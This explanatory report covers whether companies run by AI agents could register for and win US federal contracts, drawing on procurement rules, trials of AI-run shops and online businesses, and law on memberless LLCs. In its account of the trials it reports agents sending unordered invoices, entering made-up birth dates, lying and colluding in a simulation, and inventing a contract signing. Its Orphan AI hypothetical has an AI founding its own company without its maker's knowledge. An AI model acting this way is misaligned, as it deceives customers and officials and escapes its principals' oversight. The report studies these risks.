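# Government procurement controls and contracts won by autonomous AI agents

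## How US federal contracts are awarded and what an AI-run bidder is

Government procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by public bodies. The US federal government does most of its buying under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook more than forty years old that covers every step from the first statement of a need to the last payment. Much of its protection against fraud depends on there being someone behind every bidder whom the government can identify, question, sue or ban from further contracts.

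An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can read a request for bids, write a reply, fill in web forms, send email and spend money. Several agents together could do most of a small service firm's office work and some of the work its clients pay for. Procurement officials therefore need to know whether a company run by AI agents could register, bid for and win public contracts with no human behind it, and which existing controls would stop it.

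The FAR is being rewritten, and for now both the codified text and the overhauled text are in use. In 2025 the FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the FAR, began posting new text part by part, and agencies adopted it through class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the published rule. Many agencies have already issued solicitations and contracts on the new terms, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, with four of twelve planned proposed rules, as Wiley reported in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). OMB (2026), the White House budget office, described these four as the first of three releases.

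### One small contract, from formation to audit

Suppose a new company wants to caption training videos for a federal agency under a one-year, $200,000 contract. The work is all digital, so AI agents could plausibly do all of it. The agency may use simpler procedures because the price is below the simplified acquisition threshold, currently $350,000 for most purchases. At each stage, it matters whether the rules require a natural person (a human being) or only a legal person, which can be a company.

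**Formation.** A company is formed under state law when somebody files a short document with a state office. Procurement rules play no part in this. The first requirement for a human comes from tax administration, before any contracting official is involved. The company needs a taxpayer number, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires the application to name an individual as the "responsible party".

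**Registration.** Part 4 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires a bidder to have an active registration in SAM.gov, the government's System for Award Management, both when it submits its offer and when the contract is awarded. Exceptions include very small purchases that an agency pays for with a government charge card. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, tells companies to have their taxpayer number and bank details ready and to allow up to ten business days. The company registers as an entity, but a person with authority over the registration, called the entity administrator, must act for it.

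**Bidding.** The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign a contract for an agency. *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), a provision of the codified FAR, limits each officer to the powers that a superior has delegated in writing, and forbids entering into any contract until the officer has ensured that it meets all legal requirements. For the captioning job, the officer would probably follow the simplified procedures in Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers commercial products and services. The officer sends out a request for quotations, compares the replies and issues a purchase order to the winner.

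SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*, from a legal blog on small-business contracting, interprets the new text as allowing officers to approach suppliers directly for purchases of this size, without a public notice on SAM.gov. An unknown company, whether run by people or by an AI, might therefore never hear about the contract.

The FAR defines an offeror as an entity that makes an offer or bid. It does not require a human to write the quotation, and companies have long paid outside consultants to do so. Ownership does matter, at least for contracts that the government reserves for small businesses, as it normally does with contracts of this size. The Small Business Administration (SBA) oversees these reserved contracts, called set-asides, decides which firms count as small, and runs programs to help them win contracts. A small business must be "independently owned and operated", which is hard to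 apply to a company with no owner. Some set-asides also require a qualifying individual to own the firm and control its daily business.

**Evaluation and responsibility.** Once the officer has a preferred quotation, they can award the contract only after finding that the bidder is responsible, which roughly means able and fit to do the work. *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, a Congressional Research Service report (Manuel, 2014), describes responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, distinct from price and qualifications. Under Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the bidder must show that it is responsible, and the officer must find it nonresponsible if there is no clear indication that it is.

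The responsibility check can be light on a small contract. The officer's signature on the contract counts as the finding of responsibility, although the file should also hold the supporting papers. Officers must consult the government's database of contractor performance and integrity only for contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold. They cannot find a firm responsible or nonresponsible solely because it lacks relevant past work, which helps new firms. If an officer finds a small business nonresponsible, the case goes to the SBA, which can overrule the officer by issuing a Certificate of Competency.

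All of these standards apply to the company, and none specifically requires a human being. Above the threshold, a bidder must also certify whether its owners, officers or managers have certain convictions or bans on their records. A company with no such people could truthfully answer no.

**Award.** On the government's side, only a contracting officer can sign the contract. The FAR treats the power to bind the government by contract as one that government employees must exercise, so the signer is always a human official with a name and title.

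The rules for the seller are looser. *Subpart 4.1* of the codified FAR sets signing rules for each type of seller. An individual signs personally. For a partnership, the contracting officer must obtain a list of all the partners. For a corporation, the "person authorized to sign" signs, and the officer must confirm that this person can bind the company. An agent may sign for somebody else if the evidence of authority satisfies the officer. The limited liability company, a very common form for small firms, has no entry, but a general sentence in the codified text requires the officer to confirm the authority of any signer. The overhauled Part 4 drops that sentence from its passage on the officer's signature and keeps the duty in the entries for partnerships and corporations.

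The strongest textual support for requiring a human signer is the FAR's definition of a signature as a "discrete, verifiable symbol of an individual", attached by that individual or by someone else with the individual's "knowledge and consent". Electronic symbols count. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between the military and its contractors, has considered how verifiable a signature must be. (The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals hears disputes for most other agencies.) The government argued that an electronic signature on a contractor's claim was valid only if a trustworthy digital certificate supported it. SmallGovCon's *Federal Government Contractors Can Use Electronic Signatures for Claim Certifications, ASBCA Says* reports that the board rejected this argument because "verifiable" ordinarily means "capable of being verified".

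That reading suits honest businesses, but an AI agent running a business can type its owner's name at the foot of a document that the owner never saw. Under the FAR, the typed name is a signature only if the owner approved the document, and the contracting officer usually cannot tell from the page whether the owner did.

A purchase order may not need the contractor's signature. According to the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, a binding contract forms when the supplier accepts the order or begins substantial performance. The captioning company could bind itself by starting to caption. The contracting officer might then be the only person who signs the order, and the company's formal statements about itself would be those already in its SAM.gov record.

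Under Part 33 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a losing competitor can protest to the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the US Court of Federal Claims. GAO also audits federal agencies for Congress. Holland & Knight's *FAR Overhaul Series* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that GAO clarified in August 2025 that protests need "credible allegations that are supported by evidence". A company can file a protest with GAO without a lawyer, but it needs one to appear in the court, so a human professional has to answer for what the company files there.

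During performance, the contracting officer or an appointed representative checks that the captions are accurate and on time, as the contract requires. Some contracts also require identifiable human workers, because people who need regular access to federal buildings or computer systems must go through personal identity verification, the process behind federal identity cards. A company that only receives video files and returns text might never face that requirement.

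**Payment.** The company sends an invoice, and the agency transfers the money to the bank account in the SAM.gov record. The bank will have checked the customer when it opened the account, as banking law requires. If the company and the agency dispute a payment, the contracting officer issues a decision, which the company can appeal to one of the two boards or to the Court of Federal Claims. Larger claims must be certified by an individual with authority to bind the contractor, which is one of the clearer requirements for a natural person in the process.

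**Audit.** Most federal agencies have an inspector general, an independent official whose staff audit the agency's spending and investigate fraud against it. GAO examines whole programs, often across several agencies. Both work largely from records, and agencies must keep contract files complete enough to support later investigations. If there is evidence of fraud, prosecutors can bring a case, and an agency's suspending and debarring official can impose an exclusion, which bars a company or a person from new awards. No rule requires a human on the contractor's side for an audit to proceed, but investigators will want someone to interview, and only a human can serve a prison sentence.

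### Three kinds of AI-run bidder

The phrase "AI-run company" can describe three quite different arrangements, and the captioning business could take any of them.

In an *AI-operated company*, a human owner leaves the daily business to AI agents. For example, a woman in Ohio might be the sole owner of a captioning firm whose agents look for work, draft quotations, make the captions and send invoices. She reads a weekly summary, approves the formal certifications and can switch the agents off.

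A *fronted AI company* also lists a human owner or officer on its papers, but that person does not control the AI that runs it. For example, the sole owner on record might be a man in Nevada who receives $500 a month for the use of his name, has never read a bid, and could not stop one.

An *ownerless AI company* has no human owner, member or officer. One might arise if the founder of the captioning firm resigned and gave up every share, leaving in place a company agreement under which an AI system's decisions count as the company's own.

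The three companies differ in whether they have a human principal, a person on whose behalf the company acts and who can be held to account for it. The Ohio owner is a principal. The man in Nevada only appears to be one, and the true principal may be a hidden person who controls the AI, or there may be none. The third company has no human principal and does not claim to have one.

Treating AI-operated, fronted and ownerless companies as one problem would lead to bad rules. An AI-operated company may well be lawful, since the FAR sets no general limit on how much of a contractor's office work software may do, and a ban would also cover many ordinary firms that automate heavily. A fronted company resembles a fraud that investigators already know, in which a person lends their name to someone who can't or won't appear openly. Existing law on false statements covers much of that conduct, whether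 or not AI is involved. An ownerless company need not involve any false statement. State company law determines whether one can exist, so federal buyers would encounter one only after a state had allowed it.

The first two are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. An owner may start by reading every certification, begin approving them unread after a year without trouble, and later let the agents approve them, all with no change on paper. An investigator can start from the FAR's language on knowledge and consent, but it was written for people who sign documents one at a time, and it is unclear how it applies to an owner who gave general permission long ago.

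### Two ways to sort the checks

The government checks contractors before and after awarding a contract. Some checks concern identity (who the bidder is and who controls it), and others concern performance (whether it can do the work or has done it).

| | Identity | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before award | Validation of the company's taxpayer number; search of the exclusion list; authority of the signer | The officer's judgment of the company's money, organization, skills and record |
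| After award | Investigation of who owns or controls the company; identity cards for workers who need them | Inspection of delivered work; performance ratings; audit of invoices |

The quality of a company's work is poor evidence about whether it has a genuine owner, and vice versa. If AI agents make excellent captions, an ownerless company could pass every inspection of its work, and the agency would have no reason to look into its ownership. The Ohio firm could have a genuine owner and still deliver captions full of errors.

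An agency can tolerate discovering late that a contractor is an AI-operated company, because if the work is bad it can end the contract and pursue a firm whose owner it can find. Checks before award are weakest against the fronted company, because its name, taxpayer number and supposed owner are all real, and the owner's lack of control shows up only when somebody asks them about the business. Demanding a named human before award would stop the ownerless company at once, but sanctions after award would be much weaker. An agency can normally exclude individuals along with a company, so that the exclusion also applies to their next venture, but an ownerless company would have no individual to name.

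## Andon Market, Project Vend and other businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents real businesses to run, mostly small shops and online services. The agents have found suppliers, set prices, chosen staff and sent invoices, but most of the businesses have lost money. All of them were AI-operated companies, in which people supplied the money and could shut the business down. No published account describes an agent looking for a public tender or writing a bid, so the trials are relevant to government contracting only because some of the tasks are similar.

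### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, opened Andon Market in the city's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. The shop sells gifts, games, books and snacks. According to press reports summarized in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the startup's founders signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate credit card and instructions to open a shop. Luna runs on Anthropic's model Claude and had a budget of $100,000.

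The AI agent Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates and chose two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so a company run by people has the legal duties towards them.

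The shop has lost money. Soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months in, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. It is unclear how much of the other $40,000 went on rent, wages and fitting out the shop. Luna caused some of the waste. KTVU reported that it placed large unnecessary orders and muddled staff schedules in the first two weeks.

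Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers problems such as broken tools to "the Board". SFGate's reporter thought people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist", though he also called Luna a "decent manager". The post is the weakest of these sources, because it defends the shop against sceptics and because Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

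A dismissal in August 2026 shows in more detail how Luna and Andon Labs divide the work. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written. Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. On this evidence, Andon Labs is a genuine human principal, at least for decisions with legal consequences.

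Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that spring. It signed the lease, then gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona, the café's lead agent, advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. It did worse at purchasing, ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

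The boom in the PYMNTS headline came two weeks after the handover. By September both the café and the San Francisco shop were losing money, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs. In the post, Andon Labs attributed the losses to high rents and staff costs, and said the agents' work had improved with each better model.

### Project Vend

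Both shops followed an earlier experiment that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of that experiment, and an earlier report covers the first.

The first phase of Project Vend lasted about a month in spring 2025, according to Al-Sibai, a reporter for Futurism. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small refrigerator, baskets of snacks and a self-checkout tablet. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

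Part of this business was staged. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real email. Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. The steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they had cost. Claudius also passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

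On the night of March 31, Claudius claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer and tie. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model, but the episode matters for procurement because contractors must make many formal statements about themselves, and some newer agents have also entered false information on forms.

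By the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the business was doing much better. Claudius ran on newer models and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could see what it had paid for each item, check prices with a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. According to technews, Andon Labs thinks that by the end of 2025 the best models could run the machines at a profit.

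Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting for a new product. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. A company that uses one AI agent to check another's bids or invoices could have the same problem.

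People remained essential. Claudius had no means of paying suppliers, so a human saw every purchase before it went through, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Staff also caught several legal mistakes:

- Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone.
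- After an employee alleged, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a certain name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had won election to the post.

The last mistake is the most worrying for a government buyer, which needs to know who can legally commit a company. Outsiders did more damage than staff. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

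### Online businesses with their own bank accounts

Later trials had no physical shop and gave agents direct control of money, which makes them more like the captioning company. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model had 24 hours to grow a small business built on an iPhone app. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50.

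The same group then ran seven models side by side (Bottleneck Labs, *7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Each agent had $300, a computer, a bank account, a Stripe payment account, and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing, and most chose to sit idle for much of the time.

Two agents reached limits on outgoing email and started sending invoices instead, because Stripe emails each invoice to the customer. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, billed strangers a total of $12,350 for software audits they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive, then called it "a legitimate sales action". The other sent $81 of unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices. A federal agency would probably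 reject such an invoice after comparing it with the contract.

Andon Labs ran the most recent test, on newer models, and all 15 online businesses lost money (*Make Me a Million-Bench*). *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business, a US bank account and a debit card. The models could not approach customers uninvited and had to deliver within 24 hours. After 77 hours, the businesses had made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of computing.

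Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Most of its revenue came from funeral programs and energy-code reports that builders need for permits. Of all the work in these trials, the reports most resemble a small government service contract, because the customer wants a correct document by a deadline and the work is all digital.

The models differed in how they handled formal statements. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It sold nothing and had the smallest average loss. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did more by itself but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Faisal reports that the rules allowed no human help but also describes models handing tasks to a human, so it is unclear how independently the businesses ran.

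Agents do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending business for a simulated year, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. This suggests that current agents can pursue a business goal consistently over a long period, although the simulation probably leaves out much of what went wrong in the real trials, such as blocked email accounts and advertisements that attracted few buyers. According to a TechCrunch report cited in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026), Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded on its way to a high score in Andon's vending simulation; collusion between bidders for a public contract is a crime.

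### The tasks of a small contractor

A small contractor has to do more than a shopkeeper. The table compares its main tasks with what agents did in the trials.

| Task | What agents have done | What is untested or needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a tender | Searched the web for suppliers and products | Untested, but plausible |
| Pricing | Set prices in shops and online, sometimes below cost | Pricing a year of work in advance is untested |
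| Writing the bid | Written job advertisements, sales emails and reports for paying customers | Untested, but plausible |
| Hiring staff or subcontractors | Interviewed and chosen staff | A company or person must be the legal employer or party to the subcontract |
| Delivering the work | Sold small digital products with a 24-hour deadline | Physical work needs people; steady quality over a year is untested |
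| Invoicing | Sent invoices and payment links, some for work nobody had ordered | Somebody must answer for false invoices |
| Registering and signing | Filled in sign-up forms, sometimes with false details | The IRS needs a named responsible party, and a signature needs an individual's consent |

The poor financial results may understate how well an agent would do as a contractor. Agents in the online trials struggled most to find customers, and all 12 sales in Andon's December test came through Google advertisements. Government buyers often publish what they want and how they will choose a supplier, so finding a customer becomes a reading and writing task that suits a language model. This advantage is smaller for small purchases that agencies don't advertise.

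Cost need not be an obstacle either. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial each used about $400 of computing over three days, or roughly $49,000 a year at that rate. That is about a quarter of the $200,000 captioning contract. Making the captions would cost extra, and an agent that spent less time idle would use more computing.

Reliability is the bigger doubt. The online trials lasted one to three days, and the longer-running shops had staff who noticed when an order or decision made no sense. A captioning firm without such staff would have to handle a year of deliveries, contract changes and complaints. Its agents would also have to keep the company's formal statements accurate, and the December test suggests accuracy varies between models. Astra's caution might stall a registration until a person stepped in, while Neon's made-up dates would be false statements if they appeared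 on a federal form.

The remaining gaps are legal, so better models would not close them. In the shops, people signed the leases and a human-run company employed the staff. In the online trials, the organizers supplied the bank accounts. Both AI-operated and fronted companies can fill these gaps, the first honestly and the second with a borrowed name. Nobody appears to have tested an ownerless company, and Delaware's bill on companies managed by AI is still a draft.

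There is no known case of a company with no human in charge winning a public contract. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company using a human front would have reason to hide the arrangement. Vendors' claims of autonomy are not good evidence that it has happened, either. Andon Labs now offers outsiders its platform, Pion, which it describes as "designed to run any company fully autonomously". But according to a Russian news report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a human sets the strategy on Pion and the agents divide up the tasks. Claims that AI bid-writing tools can bid by themselves need the same scrutiny. A convincing case would need an award record and evidence of who approved the bid and who controlled the company.

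## The limited liability company with no human members

An ownerless AI company would need a legal form that can continue with no people in it. The ordinary American corporation is a poor candidate because its directors must be natural persons, as Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. The limited liability company (LLC) is more promising because its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract called the operating agreement.

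The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggests that an LLC with no members could be a useful vehicle for software that does business on its own account. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, accepts that software is not a legal person but argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm produces. Businesses already pay people according to formulas that software calculates, and courts enforce those payments. Bayern reasons that if an operating agreement can tie a payment to a program's output, it can do the same for all of the company's decisions. The LLC would still be the legal person that owns property, makes contracts and goes to court.

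### Bayern's technique

The fullest defence of the idea is Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* It has four steps:

1. A person, the founder, files the usual papers with a state to form an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment and intellectual property behind that system.
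4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The founder of the captioning company could make it ownerless in this way. A sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's money, but once the founder resigns, nobody inside the company has that power.

The software need not be especially intelligent, but a court must be able to verify its output. It would also need a way to get a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer at the start, with power only to defend the company.

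Most of this is ordinary business law. Single-member LLCs are common, and any LLC can own property. The dispute is about what happens when the only member leaves.

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. The act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. On this reading, a founder could lengthen or remove the limit before leaving the company.

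Some states' own statutes support the argument. New York allows an LLC 180 days without members, or "such other period" as its operating agreement provides. Virginia lets people form an LLC that has no members yet, and sets no default time limit for finding a new member after the last one leaves. The ordinary purpose of provisions for forming an LLC without members is to let lawyers create "shelf" companies and keep them until somebody needs one.

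The technique also relies on two features of company law. LLCs do not normally have to file their operating agreements with the state, so outsiders may not know that software is in charge. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal management wherever it does business, so Bayern thinks the technique needs only one state to allow it.

### Two LLCs that own each other

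Bayern proposes a second version in case a court rules that every LLC must have a member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. This leaves each company as the other's only member, with no human members in either.

Corporate law generally stops shares held through this kind of cross-ownership from voting, because directors could otherwise use them to entrench themselves. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. In any case, neither LLC would need to vote, because the operating agreements would already have assigned the decisions to software.

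Cross-ownership, in which two companies own each other, could make it harder for a government buyer to spot a company with no human owners. Company A could truthfully list company B as its owner on a form, and an official would have to look up B as well to discover that A owns it. If the form required A to name its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, the problem would be immediately clear because there would be nobody to name.

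Bayern also describes LLCs that keep human members but leave them powerless. In his most extreme example, 1,000 scattered strangers each take a small payment to become members, and no decision can pass unless 990 of them agree. Four people who supported the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimous consent. These companies have owners, but as in the fronted company, the people named on the paperwork do not control the business. They may be a more realistic concern for procurement officials than the zero-member LLC because they can supply a human name whenever a form requires one.

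### Choosing a lenient jurisdiction

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. LoPucki thought algorithms could lawfully control American LLCs and most kinds of company in most countries. The article mainly adds an explanation of why governments would struggle to prevent this.

States compete for the fees that companies pay to incorporate, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move its legal home to another. A state that banned companies without human controllers might therefore lose business without reducing the number of such companies. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because governments, particularly in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they charter.

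LoPucki expected these companies to do best in crime, because an algorithm has no body to arrest and no fear of punishment. That advantage would be smaller in public contracting, where the seller must register and receive payment through a bank account. The argument about lenient jurisdictions applies more directly, because federal agencies buy from companies formed in every state. An ownerless company would need to satisfy only the most permissive state's company law before facing the federal checks.

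Federal procurement checks would still apply to a limited liability company with no human members. The internal affairs doctrine does not require an agency to buy from the company, and the government can require a human signer or owner even if the state where the company was formed does not.

### Would a court accept a memberless company?

Bayern's main critic, Matt Scherer, argued in a series of essays and a 2019 law review article that courts would not accept such a company. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies heavily on statutory definitions. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject the scheme as absurd, since the legislatures that wrote these laws assumed humans would be in charge.

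Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the law sets out when an LLC can continue without members. Scherer also argued that the model act requires management by either members or managers. Bayern answers that the act defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that a company has members.

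He adds that a dissolved LLC still exists while somebody winds up its affairs by collecting what it is owed, paying its debts and dealing with lawsuits. Winding up can take years, and people who were never members can do it. Software might therefore keep some control even after the 90 days have run out.

Bayern responds to the charge that such a company is absurd by asking how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered, or who would gain if a judge undid the sale. Bayern thinks courts would be reluctant to undo finished transactions merely because the buyer had no human members.

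This argument is good for houses but weaker for government contracts. A contracting officer has to look into the bidder before award, when the government can still reject it without having to undo a transaction. A losing competitor would also have a reason to challenge the company's status, and procurement law gives it a forum for doing so.

Bayern has the stronger argument about short periods without a member. A statute that gives an LLC 90 days to find a new member must allow it to exist without one for that long. It is much less certain that an operating agreement can make the gap permanent. The drafters let the parties change the period, but probably to give companies more time to find a successor. Fagan largely follows Bayern's reading of the statutes but still calls the lawfulness of a memberless company beyond 90 days "uncertain".

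### An AI as founder

Bayern's technique starts with a willing human founder, but Fagan considers what would happen if an AI tried to found the company. In his hypothetical, a business called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI, a program that finds gaps between existing patents and drafts inventions to fill them, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc. The new company sells medical diagnostic software based on inventions that Parent has never seen, and it keeps the proceeds.

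Fagan thinks the plan would fail under current law when Orphan AI tried to form the corporation, because a corporation needs legal persons to oversee its management. The AI might in theory create an LLC or partnership without members, but only temporarily.

Fagan then supposes that the law changed and Orphan, Inc. could exist. He would give it to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Courts could hold Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI did, even if Parent was not at fault. If nobody could trace an AI to its maker, Fagan would give ownership to the first party to gain control of it, with a bounty if the AI itself were not worth the effort.

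A company with no owner on paper might therefore still have one in law. If Orphan, Inc. defrauded an agency, investigators could pursue Parent for the money, provided that they could trace the software and a court accepted the theory. The theory would not help a contracting officer who needed the owner's name before awarding the contract.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has also doubted that agentic AI could start an LLC. She told a meeting of the state's AI commission in summer 2025 that the "human touches" in Delaware's corporate governance policies would probably prevent it, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Her remark was not a legal ruling, and the article does not list the human touches. The remark counts against Orphan AI but not against Bayern's technique, in which a human files the papers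 and leaves later.

A year later, she and the businessman John Nay addressed who may run a company once it exists. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall Nay's earlier argument that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Both are promoting the AIC, Delaware's proposed legal form for companies managed by AI, so they have an interest in showing that current law leaves a gap.

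Commercial services may reduce the practical obstacles. Naïve, which sells business tools for AI agents, advertises a way to form an LLC on an agent's behalf in under five minutes and claims that rival services all require a human founder. These marketing claims show that someone expects demand, but not that a state would recognize a company with no human members.

### Laws that require a human or deny AI personhood

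Some legal systems deal with the problem by requiring a human director. In England, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. In US corporations, every director must be a natural person, although the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, lets shareholders abolish the board by unanimous agreement.

A human director does not guarantee human control. The director of an AI-run business could sign whatever the software produced, which would make the business a fronted company. Requiring a human director still helps a government buyer, because investigators can question a named person who has legal duties to the company.

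Several US states have instead tried to deny legal personhood to AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws. It lists North Dakota among those that enacted one, but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that the state's legislature removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". The table compares two laws in force with two more recent bills.

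| State | What the text does | Status | Does it reach an LLC that software controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars granting personhood to AI | Enacted in 2022 | Probably not |
| Utah | Bars state and local bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI | In force since May 2024; under challenge in court | Probably not |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and software from the definition of "person" | Passed the Senate in April 2026; reports conflict on whether it is law | Probably not, though software could not itself be a member |
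| Ohio | Bars AI from management roles in companies and from owning or controlling property | Pending in June 2026 | Probably, if the company is formed in Ohio |

The laws of Idaho and Utah largely do not cover Bayern's technique because it does not require the software to be a legal person. The LLC already has legal personhood, and the software only determines how the LLC uses it.

The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) expressly preserves the status of business entities that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022. It is unclear whether this covers LLCs formed later or only companies that existed on that date, but under either reading an LLC is not itself artificial intelligence. According to Liebman, however, the legal scholar Linda Halsey has urged Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood, arguing that it conflicts with the corporate personhood of "autonomous corporations"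 that operate through AI.

Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, which would include companies. A judge might therefore treat a memberless LLC as a disguised way of giving those rights to software, although the text offers little support for this reading because it does not mention companies controlled by AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group suing to overturn the law, also notes that the statute does not list corporations. Because the law binds only state and local bodies, it would not directly stop a federal contracting officer from dealing with the company.

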